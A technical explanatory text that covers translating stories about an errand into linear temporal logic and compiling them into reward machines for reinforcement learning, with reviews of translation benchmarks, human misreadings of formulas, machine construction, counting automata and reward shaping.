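The table compares these with ◇b ∧ ◇r, a tempting mistake that requires both events but fixes no order.

| Trace | ◇b ∧ ◇r | ◇(b ∧ ◇r) | (¬r U b) ∧ ◇r |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, r | true | true | true |
| r, b, r | true | true | false |
| r, b | true | false | false |

Every trace that satisfies the strict formula also satisfies the lenient one, but the trace r, b, r satisfies only the lenient one. Schön and colleagues use the lenient reading. They translate "visit street 5, then house 4" as ◇(street_5 ∧ ◇house_4), so a robot may drive past house 4 on its way to street 5. De Giacomo and Vardi's pattern for "ordered occurrence" is also lenient, but it requires the second event to happen at a later step than the first.

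For Nora's trip, the lenient formula ◇(b ∧ ◇r) is a better basis for a reward than the strict formula (¬r U b) ∧ ◇r. Entering the house early does no harm, and an untrained agent that tries actions at random will often walk back into the house. Under the strict formula, entering early makes the rest of the episode useless for learning, because nothing the agent does afterwards can make the formula true. Under the lenient formula, the agent can still succeed after entering early.

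The strict reading is necessary when it is dangerous for the second event to happen before the first. For example, with "the nurse checked the dose, then gave the injection", a nurse who injects, checks and injects again satisfies the lenient formula, even though the patient has had an unchecked injection. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a translator has to know something about houses and injections to choose correctly.

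### How accurately programs translate

Published accuracies for translating English into temporal logic range from below 30% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the studies test and what they count as correct.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) splits the job into parts and scores each one. Its benchmark, VLTL-Bench, has sentences about a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and traffic lights. First, lifting replaces the phrases that stand for propositions with placeholders, so "Nora got a prescription before she bought the medicine" becomes "prop_1 before prop_2". Translation then turns the lifted sentence into a formula, and grounding matches each placeholder to a condition in the agent's world. Verification tests the finished formula on one trace that should satisfy it and one that should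 not. The table gives the best result in each of the three settings, as a range.

| Part | What counts as correct | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | overlap between the phrases found and the right ones | 93.1–96.6% |
| Translation of lifted sentences | a formula with the right meaning | 100% |
| Grounding | every placeholder in the sentence matched correctly | 13.0–68.6% |
| Verification | the right verdict on both traces | 46.2–60.8% |

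A small trained model got the perfect translation score when it was given correctly lifted sentences. All the sentences come from 43 templates, which makes the task easier than translating free prose. Grounding in the warehouse was by far the hardest part. There, the models had to match phrases such as "long chair" for a bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" for a wine glass to the right object among 80 kinds. Stories also call one thing by several names.

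English and colleagues also report end-to-end accuracy of up to 46.2% for the warehouse. That seems too high, since only 13% of sentences had all their propositions matched correctly. The end-to-end figures are probably verification scores, because eight of the nine match the verification scores exactly. Checking a formula on two traces is a weak test. For example, ◇b ∧ ◇r ignores order but still accepts the good trace b, r and rejects a bad trace that contains only b. The language models in the study ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini, so the grounding results may understate what current models can do.

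Equivalence is a much stricter standard. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) counts a formula as correct only if exactly the same infinite traces satisfy it and the reference formula. Its system takes a requirement and a definition of each proposition, and rewrites the requirement in a stiff, English-like language that a program then converts into LTL. On held-out requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices, the system got 27.8% right. The best general-purpose model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five worked examples, got 15.4%. That model dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

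Their error analysis is more useful for judging automatic checks. The system discards formulas that have faulty syntax, that no trace can satisfy, or that every trace satisfies. These checks caught only 28.4% of the errors. The rest were formulas that looked sensible but had the wrong meaning. Only about a third of the formulas that passed the checks were correct. In a sample of 100 undetected errors, 41 had an operator covering too much or too little of the formula, such as (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Another 28 confused until with a related operator such as weak until.

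Schön and colleagues use the same standard of equivalence and find far higher accuracy. Their translator is a small classifier that answers questions about an instruction, such as whether it names a place to avoid and which place. For simple instructions, a program inserts the answers into patterns and joins the results with "and", as in the formula for Nora's story. For nested formulas, the classifier chooses one level of operators at a time. They compared the translator with two leading general-purpose models on three sets of sentences.

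| Test set | Small translator | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 robot instructions | 80.0% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| 1,992 sentences with unfamiliar, nested formulas | 66.3% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 95.4% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The two large models ran only once on each set, and GPT-6 Astra ran with low reasoning effort. Even so, they clearly handle simple patterns well but still get about a quarter of the nested formulas wrong. Every model received a list of candidate propositions. For the robot instructions, a hand-written rule turned phrases such as "street 5" into street_5, and the list contained everything the reference formula needed in 98.2% of cases. The list removes most of the grounding problem that VLTL-Bench exposed. The sentences were instructions rather than stories, so the models did not have to handle flashbacks.

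Both studies test equivalence over infinite traces, which can give the wrong result for finite episodes. They would mark ¬○s correct when the reference is ○¬s, although the two differ at the last step, and mark ◇□r wrong when the reference is □◇r, although the two mean the same in LTLf. The formula for Nora's story avoids ○ and does not nest □ and ◇ in this way, so the problem matters less for formulas like it.

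Comparing formulas as text is even less reliable. *RESTL*, by Fang, Jin and colleagues, trains a translator for signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measurements that vary over time. The paper shows a typical error by an earlier model, which wrote "eventually" where the sentence said that a signal "remains" below a limit. The faulty formula differs from the correct one by a single letter, so it is nearly perfect by two of the four scores used in training. One measures how much text a formula shares with the reference, and the other how close it is in length. The length score would also be perfect for a translator that wrote ¬p U b instead of ¬b U p, although that formula requires the opposite order.

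### How well people read formulas

With error rates like these, somebody has to check the result. A common argument for temporal logic is that people can read a formula and see what the agent is supposed to do, unlike with a neural network trained to produce rewards. De Giacomo and Vardi credit LTL with "intuitive appeal". *Little Tricky Logic*, by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023), tested whether researchers and learners understand it correctly. A follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, also covers LTLf. Two classes of students answered LTLf questions about a panel with three coloured lights after a lecture, and so did people at a research symposium on finite-trace logics. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

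| Task | Students, 2023 | Students, 2024 | Symposium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 1.9% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Describe a formula in English | 16.0% | 16.0% | 19.8% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 21.1% | 25.0% | 33.7% |

Describing a formula is the closest of these tasks to inspecting one, and people who knew temporal logic got it wrong about one time in six. The symposium results don't mean that experts understand less than students, because nobody explained the finite-trace rules to the participants beforehand, each person got a random selection of the questions, and only eleven claimed to know LTLf. Ten of the 24 answered within a fifteen-minute slot, while the rest finished later. Beginners did much worse at describing formulas. In a course on embedded systems, students who had only read the textbook described 48% of ordinary LTL formulas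 incorrectly. After a lecture, the figure was 39% on a harder set.

Many of the mistakes involved a missing □ or ◇, and either omission can ruin a reward. If the designer writes the duty to pay as s → ◇d, without the □, the formula applies only to step 1, when the agent is still at home and cannot steal anything, so every episode satisfies it. If the designer leaves the outer ◇ off ◇(b ∧ ◇r), the purchase has to happen at step 1, so no episode can satisfy the formula. Quansah and Bonnah's automatic checks would catch neither mistake, because they don't account for where the agent starts, and without that restriction some traces satisfy each formula and others do not.

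Until is also easy to misread. Some people in the follow-up study, including at least one person at the symposium, read it as weak until. Others assumed that the first part must become false when the second becomes true, which the definition does not require. De Giacomo and Vardi's paper gives the correct formal definition, but its explanation in words swaps the two parts. Read that way, ¬b U p would be true of every episode that does not begin with a purchase.

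People make far fewer mistakes when they judge a formula by a trace, so a reviewer should see examples as well as the formula. A program can find the most informative ones. If two candidate formulas φ₁ and φ₂ differ in meaning, some trace satisfies φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ or φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₁, and standard tools can search for it. For the two readings of "then", the search could return the trace r, b, r. The designer can then ask the storyteller whether it would be all right if Nora went back into the house, then bought the medicine, and then went home.

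## Building the reward machine

Evaluating a formula on a whole label trace gives one result, but an agent in training needs a reward after every primitive step. A reward machine provides these rewards by tracking how much of the story the agent has carried out. A designer can compile the machine from a formula, build it directly from the partial order of events, or ask a language model to write it.

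### The parts of the machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the idea, and the same team later revised the definition. In the revised version, Toro Icarte and colleagues give a reward machine five parts:

- U is a finite set of machine states.
- u₀ is the machine state at the start of every episode.
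- F is a finite set of terminal states, which end the episode. It is empty for a task that never ends.
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the latest label and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ is the reward function. In a *simple* reward machine, it takes the same two inputs and returns a number.

When the agent takes action a in state x and reaches x′, the labelling function produces the label σ = L(x, a, x′). The machine moves from its current state u to δᵤ(u, σ), and the agent receives the reward δᵣ(u, σ). In the general version, δᵣ assigns each machine state a function of x, a and x′ instead of a number. A designer could use this to penalize the agent for each step away from the house once it has the medicine.

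The reward depends on the past only through u, so it is Markovian in the pair (x, u). The policy needs both x and u as input, just as it earlier needed the bit *paid*.

The labelling function in the 2018 definition takes only the new state x′ as input, which is not enough to tell buying from stealing in Nora's errand. The revised definition adds the old state and the action as inputs.

Five propositions can form 2⁵ = 32 different labels, and δᵤ must give a next state for each of them in every non-terminal machine state. Designers usually write a condition on each arrow, such as b ∧ ¬s, instead of listing the many labels it covers. The conditions on the arrows out of a machine state must not overlap, or the machine could move to two states at once. They must also cover every label, so designers often add an "otherwise stay here" arrow.

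### Compiling a formula

A program can turn an LTLf formula into an automaton by working out, after each label, what the rest of the episode still has to satisfy. It can do this because φ₁ U φ₂ is true at a step exactly when φ₂ is true at that step, or φ₁ is true at that step and φ₁ U φ₂ is true at the next step.

The formula ¬b U p means "the agent does not buy until it gets the prescription". After the label {p}, the agent has met the requirement. After an empty label, all of ¬b U p remains to be met. After {b}, the formula is false whatever happens next. These three outcomes become the states of the formula's automaton.

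The same procedure works on the formula for Nora's whole story, (¬b U p) ∧ (¬b U m) ∧ (¬r U b) ∧ ◇r ∧ □¬s. It gives seven states.

| Machine state | Events so far | What the rest of the episode has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | none | the whole formula |
| u₁ | p | (¬b U m) ∧ (¬r U b) ∧ ◇r ∧ □¬s |
| u₂ | m | (¬b U p) ∧ (¬r U b) ∧ ◇r ∧ □¬s |
| u₃ | p, m | (¬r U b) ∧ ◇r ∧ □¬s |
| u₄ | p, m, b | ◇r ∧ □¬s |
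| done | p, m, b, r | □¬s |
| fail | a violation | nothing can satisfy it |

This kind of automaton accepts a trace if the automaton ends in an accepting state, meaning the episode could stop there and satisfy the formula. The only accepting state here is "done". At step 19 of Nora's episode, the automaton is in u₄ and can still reach "done", whereas the thief's automaton is in "fail" and can never leave it.

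To turn the automaton into a reward machine, Camacho and colleagues attach an amount to the formula and pay it at every step that ends in an accepting state. This can pay too often. If the episode continued after Nora got home, the automaton would stay in "done" and the agent would collect another 10 at every step. The pharmacy episode ends when the agent enters the house with the medicine, so the problem does not arise there. Otherwise the designer can make "done" a terminal state or add a clause to the formula. Camacho and colleagues do the latter for a robot that delivers coffee to an office. The matching clause for Nora is

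□(b → □(r ↔ final))

where "final" is true only at the last step of the trace so far. The clause holds when the agent first enters the house after the purchase. One step later that entry is no longer final, so the clause is false and stays false, and the agent gets the 10 only once.

The automaton can be much larger than the formula. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the formula's length, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. Camacho and colleagues note that existing translation tools work well in practice, and Nora's formula needs only seven states. But even some simple formulas need large automata. The formula ◇a₁ ∧ ◇a₂ ∧ … ∧ ◇aₙ requires n events in any order, and its automaton needs 2ⁿ states to track which of them have happened.

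If the designer attaches separate amounts to several formulas, the machine must track all their automata at once. Its states are combinations of their states, so their sizes multiply. The rule against theft, □¬s, needs two states, and so does the duty to pay afterwards, □(s → ◇d). Of the four combinations, only three can occur, because an agent that has not stolen anything never owes a payment.

### Building from the partial order

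The designer can also skip the formula and draw the machine directly from the ordering constraints in the stories: p before b, m before b, and b before r. Each state stands for a set of events that can already have happened, so a set that contains an event must also contain every event that has to come before it. Six of the 16 subsets of the four events meet this condition: the empty set, {p}, {m}, {p, m}, {p, m, b} and {p, m, b, r}. With a failure state for theft, the machine has seven states.

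These are the same seven states as in the compiled machine, and the transitions are nearly the same. The table shows where each label leads in the partial-order version. A dash means the machine stays in its current state.

| Machine state | {p} | {m} | {b} | {r} | {s} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: nothing yet | u₁ | u₂ | – | – | fail |
| u₁: prescription | – | u₃ | – | – | fail |
| u₂: money | u₃ | – | – | – | fail |
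| u₃: both | – | – | u₄ | – | fail |
| u₄: medicine bought | – | – | – | done, reward 10 | fail |

"Done" and "fail" are terminal states, and every transition without a stated reward gives 0. In the pharmacy example, the honest agent's trace moves the machine to u₁ at step 7, u₃ at step 12 and u₄ at step 19, and the agent receives a reward of 10 at step 30. The thief reaches "fail" at step 12 and receives no reward.

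The first four states form a diamond, with two routes from u₀ to u₃. Toro Icarte and colleagues draw the same shape for a robot that must collect coffee and mail in either order and then take both to an office. If the designer had copied a single story, only the order p, m, b, r would count, and the machine would have six states, without u₂.

Letting the agent choose its route adds only one state here, but the number of extra states grows with the number of events that can happen in any order. A story of ten events in a fixed order needs 11 machine states besides failure. If the ten events can happen in any order, it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That is still far fewer than the 3,628,800 possible orders, because the machine only has to track which events have happened. Harrison and Riedl's tree of 213 stories instead keeps a separate branch for each beginning, even where two beginnings contain the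 same events.

Mutually exclusive events make the machine smaller. If Nora can get a lift or take the bus but not both, the designer deletes every set that contains both. Optional events add sets, but the machine can still finish without them.

### When an event comes too early

The compiled machine and the partial-order machine give different results when the agent goes home before buying anything. The compiled machine moves to "fail" because the formula contains the strict reading of "then", ¬r U b. The partial-order table has a dash for this event, so that machine stays in its current state and the agent can continue.

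A designer can make this choice separately for each event. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a machine for a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. If the robot reaches the office without coffee, the machine stays in the same state. If the robot steps on a decoration, the episode ends without a reward. The early visit does no harm and the robot can repeat it later, but the damage to the decoration is permanent.

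Ignoring an event is less lenient than it sounds, because the machine also forgets it. The table compares three ways to handle Nora's errand.

| Trace | Partial order, early events ignored | Partial order, early events fail | Single order p, m, b, r, early events ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, m, b, r | reward | reward | reward |
| m, p, b, r | reward | reward | **no reward** |
| r, p, m, b, r | reward | **failure** | reward |

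In the second row, the agent withdraws the money before getting the prescription. The single-order machine can advance only on the prescription at that point, so the withdrawal doesn't change its state. After the clinic visit, it can advance only on a withdrawal, so its state doesn't change when the agent buys the medicine and goes home. To earn the reward, the agent would have to go back and withdraw money a second time.

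One remedy is to use a lasting fact such as "carries money" instead of the momentary event "withdraws money". The fact is still true after the visit to the clinic, so the machine registers it at the next step. But the machine then no longer checks whether the clinic came before the bank, so this remedy is unsuitable if that order matters.

Treating an event as failure can also encourage that event when the agent is penalised for each step. Suppose every step carries a penalty of 1, except the last step of a successful episode, and there is no discounting. A successful thirty-step episode without theft then has a total reward of −29. An agent that steals and reaches "fail" at step 12 ends the episode with −12, so learning would favour theft. The transition to "fail" needs an additional penalty larger than the total penalty for the remaining steps.

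### Machines that allow every valid plan

A partial order taken from stories can still leave out good ways of doing the task, for example because no storyteller thought of them. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses a planner to get the permitted orders instead. The designer describes each high-level action by what must be true before it and what it changes. In the pharmacy, buying requires a prescription and money, uses up both, and gives the agent the medicine.

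The planner works backwards from the goal. It picks a condition that nothing in the plan yet provides, adds an action that provides it, and repeats this until no such conditions remain. If an action would undo something that another action relies on, the planner adds an ordering constraint to prevent this. It tries every option at each point, so it finds all the partial-order plans for the goal, and the reward machine accepts any of them.

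Their example comes from CraftWorld, a grid world modelled on Minecraft. The agent can make an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed. This gives two partial-order plans, one for each bridge, and four complete sequences, because the agent can collect each bridge's two materials in either order.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under a machine with all the plans earns at least as much as the best policy under a machine with one partial-order plan. That policy in turn earns at least as much as the best one under a single fixed sequence. Any policy that completes the task under a more restrictive machine is also available under a less restrictive one, so allowing more choice cannot lower the best result. They also prove that the machine with all the plans leads to the fastest possible policy if the planner's description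 is complete enough that a fastest policy passes through the events of some plan in the right order. This guarantee no longer holds if, for example, the designer forgets that grass can make a bridge.

Because of this guarantee, a planner given the goal "at home with the medicine" would include stealing as a valid plan, since theft is a possible action. Stealing also takes the fewest steps. To rule it out, the designer has to remove the action or make payment part of the goal. The designer still needs the stories to see which possible plans people find acceptable.

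The experiments used three CraftWorld tasks: building a bridge, collecting gold, and collecting either gold or a gem. Each task had ten maps of 41 by 41 squares, and each agent trained for ten million steps on one map. Agents with the most permissive machines earned more reward than agents with single-plan machines, whose results were pooled, but took longer to reach their final level, especially on the third task. On one map for that task, the agents with the permissive machine and the gem-plan machine each took 60 steps. The agent with the rope-bridge machine took 63, and the agent with the iron-bridge machine never completed the task.

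These results fit the theorem, but the comparison favours the permissive machine. Varricchione and colleagues chose maps and starting positions where different plans were best from different places. Their pooled figures also mix good single plans with poor ones, so the figures do not show that the permissive machine beats a well-chosen plan. On the map just described, the permissive machine only matched the best single plan.

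The permissive machines are also larger than necessary because their states record sequences. For the bridge task, the construction gives nine states, with "wood, then iron" separate from "iron, then wood". Merging states in which the agent has the same materials would leave seven. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions, so merging matters more for longer tasks.

### Machines written by language models

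Writing formulas or planning descriptions still takes an expert. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the whole machine from a written description of the task and a picture of the environment. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for all the trained agents except those in one set of multi-task experiments.

One copy of the model, the generator, writes a machine as a list of states, transitions and rewards. Another copy, the critic, is instructed to check the list for missing events, unreachable or unnecessary states, and rewards that the agent could exploit. The critic then says whether the machine needs changes, and if it does, the generator revises its draft. A person can take the critic's place in any round.

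The model then writes the labelling function as a set of short Python programs, one for each event, and another critic checks the code. For a task in which the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a green square, the machine has four states:

| Transition | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ → u₁ | the agent has the key | 0.2 |
| u₁ → u₀ | the agent no longer has the key | −0.2 |
| u₁ → u₂ | a door is open | 0.3 |
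| u₂ → u₃ | the agent is at the goal | 1.0 |

The program for "has the key" checks what the agent is carrying. If the agent drops the key, the second transition moves the machine back a state and takes back the reward. Neither the formula nor the partial order for Nora's story handles lost progress.

The model also writes a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". Another model converts the instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar sentences. The policy receives the embedding instead of a state number, so what it learns about picking up a blue key can help it pick up a red one.

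Creus Castanver and colleagues added the machine's rewards to the environment's own reward, which the agent gets only for finishing the task. They compared the resulting agents with agents that had no reward machine and averaged the results over three runs.

| Environment | Task | Human help with the machine | Result with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, DoorKey | find a key, open a door, reach a square | none | higher reward than all baselines at every grid size |
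| MiniGrid, BlockedUnlockPickup | move a ball, get a key, open a door, pick up a box | none | solved; baselines made no progress |
| MiniGrid, KeyCorridor | search rooms for a key and open the right door | advice to reward crossing doors or entering rooms | solved; baselines made no progress |
| Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft | gather wood, stone and iron, then mine a diamond | none | completed the sequence; the baseline made minimal progress |
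| Meta-World, a simulated robot arm | five tasks, such as placing an object on a shelf | changes to the rewards | higher success rates in most tasks |

The MiniGrid baselines that failed included an agent with a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations, a language model that chose the actions itself, and an agent whose reward measured how well the picture matched a description of the goal. The comparisons show that the reward machines made very hard tasks learnable. They do not show how these machines compare with ones a person would write, because the baselines had no rewards for intermediate events.

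A separate test does show that the agent needs more than intermediate rewards. Creus Castanver and colleagues trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with varying rules. Agents that received only the rewards or only the embeddings did worse as the number of tasks grew, while agents that received both did not. In another demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third without further training because it consisted of familiar subtasks.

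Human help was sometimes essential. For one of the unlocking tasks, the first draft had no transition for dropping the key, and a person pointed this out. For the robot arm, the original rewards led the agent to grasp the object but never move it to its destination, so a person rescaled the rewards.

The published robot-arm machine still has a flaw that lets an agent gain reward by repeating a loop. The machine gives 0.20 for coming near the object, 0.40 for grasping it, and −0.40 for letting go, which also returns the machine to its start. Each round therefore gains 0.20, and eight rounds would add up to 1.60 before discounting, more than the 1.50 for completing the task. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that their machines preserve the best policy for the original task, but their argument depends on no loop having a positive total, and this one does. The success rates suggest that the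 trained agents usually did not get stuck in it. A standard graph algorithm can find all such loops, so designers don't have to leave this check to a person or a language model.

Other published listings have errors too. The Craftium machine uses a state it never declares, and three of its four rewards belong to transitions that do not exist. As printed, it would reward the agent only for the wood. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the mistake is probably in the printed version. The robot-arm listing may also differ from the program that the team ran. One labelling program checks whether the agent has entered the goal room by testing whether it is in the five leftmost columns, which works only if the room is always there.

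To test machine writing on a larger scale, Creus Castanver and colleagues had open models of various sizes write machines, labelling code and instructions for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, with no human help. Larger models got more of them right, and one model, Mistral-Small, was better at writing machines than labelling code. However, another language model, Qwen3-30B, did the scoring. It wrote none of the machines, but it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, one of the best performers. A judge that reads a machine can also miss errors that would appear if the machine were run on a trace. A stricter test would compare a sample of the machines with ones written by experts, since a program can decide exactly whether two finite automata behave alike.

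Two of the instructions in ARM-FM could cause trouble with stories. One tells the critic to favor as few states as possible, and a machine with a fixed order is smaller than one that allows events in any order. Nora's errand takes six states if the clinic always comes first and seven if either order is allowed, so the critic might approve the unnecessary constraint. The other instruction requires every event to be a condition on the environment's current state. "Has the medicine" is then true for both the buyer and the thief. The machine can still distinguish them by using its memory. If the medicine appears while the machine is in u₀, the agent never had the prescription or the money, so it must have stolen the medicine. In u₃, the machine can check whether the money is gone. But the language model has to add these checks itself, and a story that never mentions theft doesn't indicate that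 they are needed.

### What a finite machine cannot count

A reward machine can distinguish two histories only if a finite automaton can. It can therefore represent sequences, choices, loops and prohibitions, but it cannot count without an upper limit.

Suppose Nora collects prescriptions for her sick neighbours and then has to buy exactly one medicine for each prescription. A machine with k states cannot handle every possible number of neighbours. There are k + 1 possible counts from 0 to k prescriptions but only k states, so at least two counts must lead to the same state. From then on, the machine treats those counts the same way, although they require different numbers of purchases.

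If the designer knows there are at most ten neighbours, a finite machine is enough. It needs eleven states to count from zero to ten prescriptions, nine more to count the remaining purchases, and two for success and failure. A maximum episode length always imposes a limit of this kind, so in practice the difficulty is usually the size of the machine.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. Each transition can raise or lower a counter, and the next transition can depend on whether the counter is zero. For Nora's neighbours, one counter goes up with each prescription and down with each purchase, and the machine gives the reward when the counter reaches zero. The machine needs only two working states, one for collecting and one for buying, however many neighbours there are. A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program.

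In one of Bester and colleagues' test tasks, an agent in an office collects a random number of letters, makes one coffee for each, and delivers everything. The counting machine for this task has three working states and two counters. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of subtask and counts, so it grows with the maximum number of letters. The researchers had to write complex programs to generate these large machines, which are also hard for a person to check.

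The counters make the machine easier to write, but the policy still needs their values as input, and a table of estimated returns still needs separate entries for each value. Bester and colleagues also used ChatGPT to help specify a machine for delivering exactly one letter without breaking a decoration. That task needs no counter, so it does not show whether language models can reliably write machines with counters.

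*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) proposes another option, which is to add a stack, the same last-in, first-out list that can track nested flashbacks. A stack can match each purchase with a prescription, or check that someone closes nested boxes in the reverse of the order they opened them. One stack is not enough for the office task with an unlimited number of letters, because the agent uses up the count of letters while making the coffee and then needs the same number again for the deliveries.

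## Computing a reward at every step

The reward machine outputs zero for most steps of a story, however it was built, so the agent gets little guidance between events. Researchers have proposed several ways to add rewards at those steps, but some can change which behaviour is best.

### One training step

At step 19 of Nora's errand, the agent is in the pharmacy with the prescription and the money, and the machine is in u₃. The agent keeps an estimate Q(x, u, a) of the return for each action a when the environment is in state x and the machine is in state u. One training step goes as follows.

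1. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate for its current pair or, with a small probability ε, a random one. Here it buys the medicine.
2. The environment moves to x′, and the labelling function gives L(x, a, x′) = {b}.
3. The machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u₃, {b}) = u₄.
4. The agent receives r = δᵣ(u₃, {b}) = 0.
5. The agent updates its estimate and continues from (x′, u′).

The update is ordinary Q-learning with the machine state added:

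Q(x, u, a) ← Q(x, u, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(x′, u′, a′) − Q(x, u, a) ]

If the new state is terminal, the term with γ drops out. The street has 112 environment states and the machine has five non-terminal states, so the table covers 560 pairs.

The five steps use no history from before (x, u), so both the reward and the next pair are Markovian. The probability of reaching (x′, u′) from (x, u) with action a is T(x′ | x, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(x, a, x′)), and zero otherwise. An algorithm that is guaranteed to find an optimal policy for an ordinary Markov decision process will therefore find one here too.

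### Learning for every machine state at once

Plain Q-learning over the pairs wastes information. The designer knows the whole machine, so a program can work out what the machine would have done with the same label in any other state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. After each real step with label σ, the agent makes one update for every non-terminal machine state ū:

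Q(x, ū, a) ← Q(x, ū, a) + α [ δᵣ(ū, σ) + γ maxₐ′ Q(x′, δᵤ(ū, σ), a′) − Q(x, ū, a) ]

For example, suppose the machine ignores theft instead of moving to "fail". An agent steals the medicine, walks home and enters the house. The machine is still in u₀, so the agent earns nothing, but the same step from u₄ would have led to "done" with a reward of 10. If the estimates start at zero and α is 0.5, CRM raises the estimate for entering the house in u₄ to 5, so the agent starts to learn the last part of the honest errand before it has bought anything.

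The method needs an off-policy algorithm (one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen), such as Q-learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular CRM converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

CRM helps less when the environment state already records the story's events. If the agent enters the house empty-handed, the update for u₄ goes to the pair "carrying nothing, medicine already bought", which never occurs on this street, so a tabular agent learns nothing useful from it. The method works best when only the machine's state records what has happened. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' example, a robot passes the office before it has coffee and thereby learns the way there for later.

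They compared CRM with plain learning over the pairs and with a hierarchical method, HRM. HRM trains a small policy for each transition of the machine, such as "get the coffee", and another policy that chooses among them.

| Environment | Tasks and runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid | 4 delivery and patrol tasks, 60 runs | CRM soon solved all four optimally; HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse policies |
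| Grid modelled on Minecraft | 10 crafting tasks, 10 maps, 6 runs each | CRM and HRM were far ahead of plain Q-learning |
| Water world, a box of moving balls | 10 tasks of touching colours in order, 10 maps, 2 runs each | CRM reached the best policies |
| Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot | laps between two points in 1,000 steps, 20 runs | CRM averaged 9 laps, HRM about 6 |
| Half-Cheetah | reach a distant point past four markers, 20 runs | HRM took under 90 steps; CRM took 120 in some runs but was unreliable |

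HRM did worse than CRM on the lap task because each of its small policies learns only to reach the next point quickly. The robot ran at full speed, overshot and had to brake, whereas with CRM it learned to slow down before the turn.

The last task in the table most resembles a story, and CRM did worst on it. The robot cannot reach the end without passing the markers, so whenever it gets there, the machine is already in the right state and the counterfactual updates reveal no new reward. Nora's errand is similar, since nobody on the street can buy medicine without a prescription and money.

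The extra updates also take time. In the office grid, a run on a single task took 11.9 seconds with CRM and 2.5 without it. The ten water-world tasks together took 23.4 hours with CRM and 3.1 without it. But more computing time does not always make up for a poorer method. On the lap task, the plain learner trained for 30 million steps, which took over three days, and still did no better than a random policy.

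### Most steps still earn nothing

The machine for Nora's errand gives a reward only at step 30. CRM spreads this reward to more machine states, but only after some step produces it. An untrained agent must first complete, by chance, either the whole errand or a part of it that would have earned the reward from another machine state.

One remedy is to give a bonus for each story event. Harrison and Riedl's Quixote, for instance, gives 10 for every event the agent completes. Such bonuses still leave 26 of Nora's 30 steps with no reward, and they can change which behaviour is optimal.

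Suppose some storytellers have Nora visit a friend on the way home, meaning only that the visit is allowed, and the designer includes it as an optional event. The discount factor is 0.9, and getting home earns a reward of 1. After buying the medicine, the agent can get home in 11 steps, for a return of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Visiting the friend at step 6 delays getting home until step 15, which lowers the return to 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23. A bonus of 1 for the visit adds 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, for a total of 0.82. The agent will then always visit the friend, and any bonus above about 0.2 has the same effect.

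Repeatable bonuses, such as one for entering the house, are worse. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 case in which a simulated cyclist rode in circles to collect rewards for making progress. A machine that gives each bonus only once prevents circling, but not the detour to the friend's house.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and at each step adds

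F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here a state is a pair z = (x, u). Over an episode of N steps, each potential appears twice with opposite signs. The agent gains γᵗΦ(zₜ) for arriving at zₜ and loses the same amount for leaving it, so only the two ends remain:

total discounted shaping = γᴺΦ(z_N) − Φ(z₀)

If the potential of every terminal state is zero, this equals −Φ(z₀). The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged. In the visit example, the direct route would still beat the detour by 0.12.

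A reward machine is not itself a shaping method. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it represents the structure of the reward, and shaping is one of several uses for that structure. To get potentials from it, Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision process in which the "agent" can choose any label it likes. The value of a machine state is then

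v(u) = max over σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

with v = 0 for terminal states. Nora's machine needs four transitions from start to finish. With a reward of 1 for the last and γ = 0.9, the values, working backwards, are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. (The states u₁ and u₂ share the value 0.81, so the order of clinic and bank makes no difference.)

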